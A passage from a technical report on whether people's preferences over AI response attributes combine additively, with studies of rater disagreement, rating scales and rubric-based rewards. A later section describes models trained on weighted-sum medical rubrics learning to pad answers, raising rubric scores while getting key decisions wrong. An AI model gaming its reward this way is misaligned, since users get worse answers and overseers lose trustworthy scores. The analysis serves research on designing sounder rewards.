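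Attributes with more than two levels need a separate number for each level. Suppose the first point of helpfulness is worth more than the last, but the model assumes every point is worth the same. If helpfulness is correlated with honesty, the diminishing value of helpfulness can look like an interaction between the two attributes.

Log loss, which reward-model training minimises, is a better measure of fit than accuracy, because a small interaction might improve the predicted probabilities without changing any predicted winner, leaving accuracy the same. The earlier example compared honest responses that differ only in helpfulness, with half the pairs harmless and half harmful. An additive model has to predict 57% for both kinds of pair, although the true shares are 88% and 27%. Adding the interaction improves both measures here, lowering log loss from 0.68 to 0.47 and raising accuracy from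 57% to 81%.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar test on a conjoint survey, in which people chose between proposals for AI regulation that varied in three attributes. The analysis covered all two-way and three-way interactions and allowed for correlation between a respondent's answers. In the three-way model, the interaction between safety objectives and government authority was significant ($p = 0.03$), but the additive model was a reasonable approximation. Because several interactions were tested, a single $p$-value of this size is weak evidence of an interaction.

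Other studies start with a more flexible model. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees to predict human choices between answers to maths and logic questions from 12 attribute scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Decision trees can represent interactions, but the study didn't compare them with an additive model, so it doesn't show whether interactions improved the predictions. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) describes how to extract interactions from a flexible model by averaging its predictions at each level of an attribute and subtracting the attribute's own contribution.

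A further test is whether any weights could explain one person's choices. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, applied it to 80 MultiPref raters, using each rater's own judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For pairs in which the attributes conflicted, they searched for positive weights that reproduced the rater's overall choices. They found such weights for all but 2 raters when using up to four pairs per rater, and for all but 4 when using up to eight.

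This is weaker support for additivity than it looks, because few raters had a real chance of failing. Only 67 had any conflicting pair and only 50 had two or more, while weights existed for every rater when the test used a single pair. The test also makes no allowance for error, so an additive rater could fail it through one careless choice. The weights predicted new choices only moderately well. Where they settled a conflict in later data, they predicted the wrong response in 16 of 106 cases.

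### Finding the factors

If a team doesn't know which of six attributes interact, it has 32,768 possible structures to consider, because each of the 15 pairs may or may not interact. Ten attributes form 45 pairs and allow about 35 trillion structures. These counts leave out interactions among three or more attributes. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) studies models with the same restriction, in which every term involves one or two attributes. It proves that if the ranking of each attribute's levels never depends on the other attributes, the team can choose terms that never fall as an attribute improves. Such terms are easier to inspect than those in the running example, where helpfulness sometimes makes a response worse.

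The simplest search starts with an additive model, adds the pair of attributes that most improves predictions on held-out data, and repeats until no pair helps. If it selects helpfulness with honesty and helpfulness with harmlessness, the factors are {h,t} and {h,s}. If it also selects honesty with harmlessness, the team should test for a three-way interaction before accepting three separate pairs.

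When we test pairs one at a time, other interactions missing from the model can bias the estimate, but including them all can make the estimates unstable. Blackwell and Olson explain both problems in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions*. A common compromise is to include every pair but penalise large coefficients, so that weak interactions shrink towards zero.

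The search can also begin by dropping attributes that don't matter. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) presents a randomisation test for finding them. In an experiment that assigns attribute levels at random, the test reassigns them many times by computer and checks how often their link with choices is at least as strong as in the real data. The test detects attributes that matter only through interactions, but it requires random assignment, and the attributes of ordinary chatbot responses aren't randomly assigned.

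Fifteen tests at the 5% level produce 0.75 false alarms on average, so the team should confirm the results with edited pairs. Each interaction takes 1,400 comparisons to test this way, so confirming three candidates takes 4,200, while testing all 15 pairs of attributes would take 21,000.

In *Utilities as Random Variables*, which dates from 2000, Chajewska and Koller (2013) developed a search that lets different groups of people have different factors. At each step, the program adds an attribute to a factor, removes one or starts a new factor, and keeps changes that make the data more probable under the model. They applied it to the utilities that 51 women gave to 22 possible outcomes of prenatal testing. The best models had three groups with different factors, although ordinary linear regression had found no useful structure in these data. Chajewska and Koller caution that the sample is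 too small to establish the true structure.

In their simulations with three attributes and one group, the search program needed between 100 and 750 simulated people to recover two overlapping factors. With two groups and at most 100 people, it always returned one additive group and one in which all the attributes interacted, whatever the true structure. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right. Each simulated person also supplied utilities for whole outcomes, which are much more informative than a single choice between two responses.

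### Pooling raters who disagree

Raters can each have additive preferences and still look non-additive as a group. Suppose rater 1 values helpfulness at 3 and honesty at 1, while rater 2 has the opposite values. Both follow the Bradley-Terry model and answer equally often:

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful, against neither | 95% | 73% | 84% | 1.67 |
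| Only honest, against neither | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.67 |
| Both, against neither | 98% | 98% | 98% | 4.00 |
| Both, against only honest | 95% | 73% | 84% | 1.67 |

If the pooled log-odds were additive, the third row would be 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34. An analyst who looked at the first three rows would therefore report an interaction of 0.66, although neither rater has one.

The test with edited pairs avoids this mistake because it compares the first row with the last, and their difference is zero. But both conditions need the same mix of raters. If rater 1 answered all the questions about honest pairs and rater 2 answered all those about dishonest pairs, the test would show an interaction of 2.

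Pooling can also hide real interactions. Suppose helpfulness is worth 2 to one rater if the response is honest and nothing if it is dishonest, and the reverse for another rater. On average, they choose the helpful version 69% of the time whether the responses are honest or dishonest, so the pooled interaction is zero.

Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual votes in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred the first response and at least one significantly preferred the second.

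Some of this disagreement would occur even if all raters had the same utilities. If four identical raters each have a 73% chance of choosing the better response, they all agree only 29% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues also examined disagreements by hand, and they attribute over 75% of them to matters such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the divided pairs they examined from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the responses. An apparent interaction involving length is therefore especially likely to come from pooling raters.

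Reward models usually don't reflect this disagreement. The ones Zhang and colleagues tested predicted similar score differences for pairs that divided raters and pairs on which raters agreed, even after the models were trained on every individual vote.

One alternative is to model several groups of raters. *MiCRo* (2025) treats choices as a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, whose proportions depend on the prompt. Such models are limited because pairwise choices alone do not identify hidden types of rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. If the team records who made each choice, it can also compare one person's answers across questions. With enough answers per person, it can estimate each rater's interaction separately and look at the average and the spread.

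### Errors in attribute levels

Coarse labels can also create an apparent interaction. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* (Thoresen, 2019) shows this for continuous variables divided into categories. Suppose utility is $h + t$, each attribute runs from 0 to 2, and a rubric passes only level 2. If helpfulness and honesty are positively correlated, responses that pass one criterion and fail the other will mostly be at level 1 on the one they fail. Responses that fail both might average 0.5 on each. The average utilities are then 4 for passing both, about 3 for passing one and 1 for passing neither. The apparent interaction is about 4 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −1, although utility is additive.

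Random errors in ratings tend to make interactions harder to detect. If random error makes up 30% of the variation in each of two unrelated attribute ratings, it makes up about half of the variation in their product, so the estimated interaction shrinks by roughly half.

The results also depend on whose ratings an analyst uses. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 MultiPref choices for which one response was better on at least one attribute and worse on none. The rater's overall choice contradicted their own attribute judgements in 0.6% of these cases, but it contradicted the average judgements of the other three raters in 28.8%. The gap was almost the same when they used one other rater instead of an average. An analyst who explains one person's choices with other people's ratings will therefore find many apparent violations that come from differences in perception. The 0.6% may be too low,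 since raters may adjust their attribute judgements to match their overall choice.

A halo effect doesn't always create an interaction. If helpfulness raises every honesty rating by the same amount, the weights are wrong but the model is still additive. Errors that raters notice in only some responses are a bigger problem, because they can look like an interaction. Suppose a false claim lowers utility by 4, but only if the rater notices it. Crowdworkers appear to notice about 57% of errors in cautious responses and 9% in assertive ones, based on Hosking and colleagues' figures. They would then choose the accurate version 77% of the time in cautious pairs and 54% in assertive pairs, which looks like an interaction of about 1.1 between honesty and tone. Telling raters which claim is false would show whether they value honesty differently in cautious and assertive responses.

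### Missing attributes and unsuitable scales

Leaving an attribute out of the model can produce a false interaction between the others when the missing attribute accompanies a particular combination of them. If only responses that are both helpful and honest are long, and length adds 1 to the rating, a regression that omits length will show an interaction of 1 between helpfulness and honesty. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how language models portray people with different combinations of social attributes, guards against this problem by including all six attributes in its additive model. If a group happened to include unusually many poor people, the effect of poverty would appear as an interaction in a model of only two other attributes.

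A rating scale's upper limit can make attributes appear to interact when their effects are additive. Suppose the scale stops at 5, a response that is neither helpful nor honest deserves an overall rating of 3, and each attribute adds 1.5. A response with one attribute gets 4.5, and a response with both should get 6 but can only get 5. The interaction calculated from these ratings is 5 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 3 = −1.

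Win rates have a similar limit. Suppose a team compares four versions of a response with a fixed reference response, and helpfulness and honesty each add 2 to the log-odds of winning, whether or not the other is present. The win rates might be 50% with neither attribute, 88% with one and 98% with both. Helpfulness then raises the win rate by 38 percentage points if the response is dishonest and by 10 if it is honest.

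In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) studied these errors in simulated data with no interactions. When about 88% of the yes-or-no outcomes were "yes", a linear model found false interactions much more often than the expected 5% of the time. Larger samples made this worse, because the bias stayed the same while the margin of error shrank. Logistic regression kept the rate at 5%. They also describe a study of depression that found an interaction between genes and trauma with a linear model but not with a logistic one.

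For ratings with a floor or a ceiling, Domingue and colleagues obtained the correct error rate with a Tobit model, which treats a rating at the ceiling as "this high or higher" and a rating at the floor as "this low or lower". Unequal steps between ratings are harder to correct for, because researchers rarely know how unequal they are.

The test with edited pairs is less sensitive to the choice model. As long as a fixed, increasing curve converts utility differences into probabilities, equal differences produce equal probabilities, so additive raters pass whether or not the curve is the Bradley-Terry one. The curve affects only the estimated size of an interaction. But the test assumes that raters are equally consistent in both conditions. If helpfulness is always worth 1 but raters are twice as consistent when both responses are honest, the log-odds are 2 in that condition and 1 in the other,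 which gives an estimated interaction of 1 when there is none.

This could happen if raters hurry through some pairs. In the drift-diffusion model, which Kaufmann and colleagues used to simulate raters, people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes choices quicker and less consistent. A team could repeat some questions in each condition to measure consistency.

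Neither the curve nor differences in consistency can explain a preference that changes direction. The example rater's shares of 88% and 27% fall on opposite sides of 50%, so different consistency can't explain them, as it might for shares of 88% and 73%. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) discusses this distinction in psychology, where a change of scale can remove interactions that don't involve a reversal.

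### When an interaction is large enough to matter

With enough data, a team will find some interaction between almost any two attributes. The practical importance of an interaction depends on how many rankings an additive reward would get wrong by leaving it out.

For the example rater, the additive utility that best fits the eight outcomes by least squares gives helpfulness −1, honesty 2.5 and harmlessness 3.5:

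| Outcome (h, t, s) | 111 | 011 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 000 | 110 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's utility | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Additive approximation | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The rater has a strict preference in 26 of the 28 pairs. The approximation reverses only one of these, but that pair contains the two best outcomes. An additive reward would favour an honest, harmless but unhelpful response over one that is honest, harmless and helpful, so training would push the language model towards unhelpfulness. A team should therefore count changes in the top-ranked response as well as reversed pairs.

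Leaving out small interactions matters much less. If all combinations of levels are equally common, leaving out one interaction between two-level attributes changes the utility difference between any two outcomes by at most half the size of the interaction. Leaving out an interaction of 0.3 can therefore reverse the order of two outcomes only if their utilities differ by less than 0.15, and raters split about 54 to 46 or more evenly on such pairs.

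To apply this to real responses, the team can have its current language model write several responses to each of a few hundred new prompts. The team then ranks the responses to each prompt with an additive utility and with one that includes the interaction. To see how many reversals between the two rankings come from estimation error alone, it also fits the additive utility separately to two random halves of the rater data and counts how often the two fits rank responses differently.

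A workable rule is to include the interaction if it reverses more rankings than estimation error does and changes the top-ranked response for at least 2% of prompts. The 2% threshold is a judgement, and a team might reasonably set it lower for reversals that put a harmful response above a harmless one.

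## Which attributes interact in judgements of AI responses

Studies of AI feedback rarely test directly whether attributes interact in people's preferences. Some find that a reward model learns two objectives less well together than separately, which is a conflict between objectives. Others find that an attribute matters more for some prompts than for others. In both cases, utility could still be additive for responses to any one prompt.

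### Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of responses, to ask how often attribute judgements settle the overall preference without any weights. Their rule picks a winner only if one response is better on at least one attribute and worse on none. It makes no decision if each response has an advantage, or if the two are equal on all three attributes. They applied the rule to 4,847 judgements by 80 raters, using either the rater's own attribute judgements or the average of the other three raters':

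| | Rater's own judgements | Other raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the rule decides | 3,369 (69.5%) | 3,863 (79.7%) |
| Of these, pairs with an overall preference | 3,269 | 2,840 |
| Preferences that contradict the rule | 23 (0.7%) | 847 (29.8%) |

The gap between the two error rates, described in the previous section, is consistent across raters. Using a rater's own judgements instead of other raters' gave a lower error rate for 73 of the 80 raters and a higher one for none. Switching to other raters' judgements added 1,071 decisions, but the extra coverage in the last column is of little use because the rater had no overall preference in 938 of them.

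The low error rate supports monotonicity, which means that improving one attribute without worsening another never makes a response worse. This is a weaker condition than additivity. Here are invented utilities for two raters who care about helpfulness and truthfulness:

| | Neither | Only helpful | Only truthful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater with an interaction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

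Both raters rank the four outcomes in the same order, so the rule works equally well for each rater. The interaction shows only in the strength of their preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the additive rater chooses "both" over "only truthful" 73% of the time, and the other rater does so 99.9% of the time.

Monotonicity rules out some interactions. The rater in the running example prefers an unhelpful response to a helpful one if both are honest and harmful, and that preference would count as an error. Only 23 errors of any kind occurred, so such reversals must be rare in MultiPref. Perhaps few of its pairs contain two equally harmful responses, or perhaps raters don't call a response more helpful when they think the help does harm.

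Weights and interactions can change the predicted winner only in pairs that the rule leaves undecided. When applied to raters' own judgements, the rule leaves 1,478 pairs undecided, but the rater had no overall preference in 1,232 of them. The remaining 246 make up 7% of all the preferences in the sample, and some of those come from pairs with no difference on any attribute. The individual weights that Pan and colleagues fitted for undecided pairs were wrong about 15% of the time. Interactions could have caused some of these errors, but so could carelessness or an attribute that raters weren't asked about.

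In 73 pairs, all four raters agreed about which response was better on each attribute, or that the two were equal. The attributes favoured different responses in 23 of these pairs, and in seven of the 23 some raters preferred one response overall while others preferred the other. No such split occurred in the remaining 50 pairs. In four of the seven, some raters who had recorded identical strengths of preference on every attribute still disagreed about which response was better overall. This suggests that raters weigh the attributes differently, which they could do even if each had an additive utility.

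A rater with additive preferences who prefers an honest, unhelpful response to a dishonest, helpful one when both are harmless should have the same preference when both are harmful. Researchers could test this prediction, but not with MultiPref, because it doesn't record how harmless each response is.

### Conflicts that a simple sum predicts well

In a second dataset, HUMAINE, a plain sum predicts overall preferences very well. People compared two AI models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, and then chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues gave the four criteria equal weight, so the predicted winner is the model that leads on more of them. The results for 25,162 overall preferences were:

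| Criteria | Overall preferences | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One model leads on at least one and trails on none | 22,437 | 196 (0.9%) |
| Three favour one model, one favours the other | 723 | 28 (3.9%) |
| Two favour one model, one favours the other, one is equal | 2,002 | 263 (13.1%) |

Another 1,681 people preferred one model overall although neither model led on more criteria, so the sum made no prediction for them. These cases and the 487 wrong predictions make up 8% of all overall preferences, so even a perfect rule with unequal weights and interactions could improve on equal weights only for that 8%.

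The three-to-one conflicts also allow a rough check on whether safety works as a veto, an extreme interaction in which a model that lost on trust, ethics and safety would lose overall however well it did on the rest. The published counts imply that trust, ethics and safety was the only criterion against the majority in 225 of the 723 cases, and that the overall judgement agreed with it in 14 of them (6.2%). In the remaining 498 cases, a different criterion was alone against the majority, and the overall judgement agreed with it in 14 (2.8%). Safety may therefore have somewhat more weight than the others, though the gap is barely larger than chance would explain. There is no sign of a veto, but most of these conversations probably involved small differences in safety rather than a dangerous answer.

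Halo effects may explain part of the sum's success. The same person judged the criteria and chose the winner, so one general impression could have influenced all five answers. Like MultiPref, HUMAINE is also limited because it records which model was better on each criterion but not how good either was. Still, there is little reason to add interactions when predicting winners in data like these.

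### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

The 54 small reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on HH-RLHF show a conflict between objectives. Of the test items that at least one specialised model got right, the models trained on both objectives got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, a share called retention.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. AlpacaEval tests ordinary instruction following, while the adversarial parts of LLMBar include worse answers that look better on the surface. The average accuracies on one part of each were:

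| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (hard) | 16% | 96% | 94% | 0.96 |
| LLMBar (adversarial, "neighbor") | 74% | 23% | 21% | 0.24 |

On both tests, the mixed models performed much like the models trained only on helpfulness. Retention was low on LLMBar because the harmlessness models got many items right that the mixed models missed. So the mixed models had lost hardly any skill at ordinary helpfulness tasks. They may have resembled the helpfulness models because HH-RLHF contains far more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness comparisons.

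Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the neurons they linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both. They copied the activity of these shared neurons from specialised models into a mixed one. Activity from the helpfulness model pushed the mixed model's scores in the opposite direction to activity from the harmlessness model. This is good evidence that the two objectives compete for the same parts of a small network.

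Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in a small model's training even when the rater's preferences are additive, so the conflict isn't evidence that the two attributes interact in anyone's preferences. In the additive utilities from the start of the report, helpfulness is worth up to 3 and harmlessness up to 5. For a recipe request, a full answer is worth 3 + 5 = 8 and a refusal 0 + 5 = 5, so the rater prefers the answer. For a request to plan a robbery, a full plan is worth 3 + 0 = 3 and a refusal is still worth 5, so the rater prefers the refusal. A small model that can't tell the two requests apart is therefore trained both for and against refusing. Conversely, a larger model might learn a real interaction without any such conflict.

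### When more help makes a response worse

The main argument that helpfulness and harmlessness interact is the earlier example of robbery plans and recipes. More detail makes a robbery plan worse but a recipe better, and an additive utility seems unable to represent both.

That conclusion depends on how the developer defines harmlessness, because a finer scale for harm can remove an apparent interaction. Suppose harmlessness has three levels, and the vague plan has medium helpfulness and medium harmlessness. With the same additive utilities, the vague plan is worth 2 + 3 = 5 and the detailed plan is worth 3 + 0 = 3. The sum ranks them correctly because the extra detail also lowers harmlessness. But if the only label is "assists a crime" or "does not", both plans have the same level of harmlessness, and an additive utility has to favour the detailed one.

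Helpfulness and harm still interact if people dislike extra help even when the amount of harm is fixed. A direct test would compare two equally harmful responses, one of which serves the user better, perhaps because it is easier to follow. Editors might struggle to write such a pair, since a plan that is easier to follow may also be easier to carry out, and so more harmful.

Some rater data address the related question of whether people value help less when the user has a bad motive. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to play the part of a chatbot user with a given motive. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. Each participant rated eight responses, 3,840 in all, on several seven-point scales, including one for how ethically appropriate the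 response was given the motive.

Full compliance got the highest ratings under both motives. The other responses scored lower on ethical appropriateness by these amounts:

| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 3.05 | 1.66 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 1.92 | 0.97 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.02 | 1.41 |
| Vague answer without an explicit refusal | 0.66 | 0.56 |

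These figures are sums of coefficients from the published regression. Zheng and colleagues conclude from individual coefficients that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. But the regression has eleven coefficients for only ten combinations of motive and response, so the data don't determine the individual values. The sums are still meaningful, and they show that a direct refusal worsened judgements about half as much when the motive was malicious.

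The value of helping therefore depended on the motive, but it never became negative. An additive utility could produce this dependence on context. The same instructions for lighting a fire do more harm when given to someone destroying evidence. Moving from refusal to compliance then raises helpfulness but lowers harmlessness, which makes compliance less attractive even if the two attributes don't interact.

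The study is also a weak test of how people judge seriously dangerous responses. Most of the questions were mild, such as requests for classic jokes or the benefits of a balanced diet, and Zheng and colleagues screened the responses to make sure none contained harmful content. Participants rated each response while playing the person who had asked for it, so someone playing a criminal may have judged it from the criminal's point of view. A developer would care more about the views of people the response might hurt.

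The motive affected reward models' scores more strongly than it affected the participants' ratings. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. For these same kinds of question, most of them switched from favouring full or vague answers to favouring direct or explained refusals when the motive was malicious.

### Accuracy, length and the kind of prompt

People who compare chatbots penalise small errors only slightly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 English-language votes from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses from two models. A language model scored the factual accuracy of each response from 0 to 10, where a 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim. When two responses are alike in style and come from the same model, a user with average tastes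 has a 57% chance of choosing one that scores 10 over one that scores 7, and a 73% chance of choosing a 7 over a 3.

A point of accuracy is therefore worth about 0.8 units of utility near the bottom of the scale and about 0.1 near the top. Compared with a perfect response, the estimated loss of utility is 0.29 for a score of 7, 1.3 for a 3 and 2.9 for a 1. An additive utility can represent this difference, but a weighted sum of raw scores can't.

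The cost of inaccuracy also depends on the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with three numbers, which they derived from its text and from the features of winning responses. The first is highest for prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and full of lists, tables and bold text. Raising it by one standard deviation multiplies every loss from inaccuracy by 0.58 and makes length more valuable. Their estimates imply these choice rates for a user with average tastes:

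| Choice | Average prompt | Prompt that favours long, formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score over a 7 | 57% | 54% |
| 7 over a 3 | 73% | 64% |
| Longer response over a shorter one | 60% | 63% |
| Longer response with a 7 over a shorter perfect one | 52% | 59% |

"Longer" here means longer by one standard deviation. The second prompt number matters more for length. Raising it by one standard deviation increases the longer response's share from 60% to 66%.

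A difference in how consistently people choose can't explain this pattern, because it would make accuracy and length both look more important or both look less important. Users may instead find it harder to notice errors in a long, formatted answer. The accuracy scores may also be less reliable for such answers, which would make accuracy look less important than it is. When a second language model checked a sample, the two judges disagreed about whether accuracy was low, medium or high in 27% of cases with very long prompts or responses, compared with 17% of other cases.

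The model assumes that the prompt changes the size of the accuracy curve but not its shape. If so, a score of 7 has the same local value for every prompt, because its position between the best and worst scores does not change. A developer could then ask the local questions about accuracy once and repeat only the anchor questions for different kinds of prompt. Fradkin and colleagues did not report a test of this assumption.

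They also assumed that accuracy and style contribute separate terms to utility, so their estimates can't show whether an error matters more in a long response than in a short one, or in an assertive response than in a cautious one. The model still predicted votes that weren't used to fit it fairly well. Its probabilities were close to the actual shares, although it was somewhat overconfident about the most lopsided choices.

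This supports an additive utility whose weights vary with the prompt and the user as a reasonable approximation. But such a model can predict well on average while overestimating how much errors count against short responses and underestimating how much they count against long ones. Researchers could check this with the same data by adding an interaction term for accuracy and length and testing whether it improves predictions for the 12,921 votes set aside for testing. Any interaction they found could still reflect what users notice, as with the crowdworkers who missed most errors in assertive responses.

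### Reasoning, toxicity and the type of conversation

The PRISM data show a similar dependence on the topic of conversation. Participants chose whether to talk about any topic, their personal values or a controversial subject. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,960 of these conversations. They used an automated classifier to estimate the probability that each response showed qualities such as reasoning, nuance, compassion or toxicity. They then ran a separate regression for each type of conversation to estimate how these qualities affected a response's odds of getting the participant's highest score.

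Reasoning and nuance, which the analysis combined into one measure from 0 to 1, mattered in all three types:

| Type of conversation | Published increase in odds for a rise of 0.1 | Increase with compounding | Odds multiplier from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any topic | 11.5% | 8% | 2.2 |
| Personal values | 26.8% | 14% | 3.7 |
| Controversial subject | 32.8% | 16% | 4.3 |

The published percentages divide the increase from 0 to 1 by ten. In a logistic regression, however, each step multiplies the odds, so a rise of 0.1 has the smaller effect shown in the third column. The three types rank in the same order either way. Judging by the precision of the pooled estimate, the lower figure for conversations on any topic probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between the other two could be chance.

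The effect of toxicity on scores varied more sharply. In conversations about controversial subjects, more toxic responses were more likely to get the highest score, but Kyrychenko and colleagues found no clear effect in the other two types of conversation. People whose prompts were more toxic also gave relatively higher scores to toxic responses. A developer who estimated one weight for toxicity from all the conversations would miss these differences.

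The participants chose their own topics and wrote their own prompts, so these patterns could come from the topic, the wording or the kind of person who raises the topic. In each case, the value of an attribute depends on something outside the response. The regressions did not test whether the attributes of a response interact. Kyrychenko and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of reasoning and nuance to get the combined measure because the two were too closely correlated to separate. To find out whether people value nuance more in a well-reasoned answer, researchers would need responses that have one quality without the other.

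## Reward functions that allow for interactions

The usual way to combine scores on several criteria into one reward is a weighted sum. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the response scores $s_i$ on it, between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

In an additive reward function, a given score on one criterion adds the same amount whatever the other scores are, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Raters often accept this trade-off, for instance when they prefer a curt answer to a polite but less accurate one. An additive function is wrong when no other quality can make up for the one that is missing.

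Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever, and a rubric gives the answer 4 points for saying when the baby needs urgent care, 3 for explaining how to measure the temperature and 3 for advice on keeping the baby comfortable. An answer that covers only urgent care earns 4 points, while one that covers only the other two earns 6.

### What training does with a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on small language models trained on medical rubrics with this rule. It scores them in two ways on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria from physicians. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

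Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria. Two language models that compared medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

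The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

To find out whether the sum was to blame, they kept the criteria and changed other parts of the reward:

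| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separately scored criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

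A failure clause names something that voids a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Rewritten groups with partial credit reached 36.3, so all-or-nothing credit was not essential. In all the more successful rewards, the judge assessed criteria together instead of scoring each one alone.

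This is good evidence that aggregation matters, but aggregation explains only part of the decline. All the rubric-trained models in the table scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness, whereas a model trained to imitate example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3. Language models, not clinicians, graded appropriateness. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

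### Why small errors grow in training

A reward can rank nearly all collected pairs correctly and still fail as a training signal. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probability of each response and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

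Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses are padded answers that miss the key decision, and the reward function wrongly scores them 1 point above all other responses, which score equally. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one padded and one ordinary answer, so the error lowers accuracy on random pairs by at most 2 percentage points. After ideal training, padded answers make up 2.7% of responses if $\gamma$ is 1, 60% if it is 0.2 and 99.6% if it is 0.1.

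The same applies to a judge's mistakes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that scoring errors only add noise when the responses are fixed, but become incentives when a model learns from the scores. Errors about the best responses are especially harmful. In the earlier eight-outcome example, the additive approximation reversed the order of only one pair, but that pair contained the two best outcomes.

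### Gates and groups that must hold together

A gate prevents compensation for chosen criteria. Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional and use the reward

$$R = m \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $m$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise $m$ is 1. This is an extreme interaction, because the additional criteria are worth their full weight when the essential ones hold and nothing when they fail. A gate needs no extra utilities, only a label for each criterion and a pass mark.

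On tasks that combine images and text, their method beat a reward based on checking final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But the method also checked criteria more reliably and rescaled scores, and the main experiments did not test the gate separately.

Gates also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. The judge in this study scored 95.0% of criteria correctly, but it scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of responses. One mistake about an essential criterion can remove the whole reward or give it to a response that should get none.

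The groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are less drastic, because a failed group loses only its own weight. If $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$, and the criteria in group $k$ are independent, the expected reward from a group with weight $W_k$ is

$$W_k \prod_{i \in k} p_i.$$

The benefit of improving on one criterion therefore depends on the others. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, a sum always adds a quarter of the group's weight for each criterion met. Under the joint rule, going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it raises the expected reward by an eighth of the group's weight if the other three are each met half the time, and by 86% of it if they are each met 95% of the time.

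Joint requirements can make the reward too coarse. When the researchers put all criteria into one group, all the responses sampled for a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time. Training relies on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so these sets of responses provided no training signal.

### Pairwise factors

A GAI utility can express interactions between a gate and a plain sum. For criteria that are either met or not, a model with pairwise factors is

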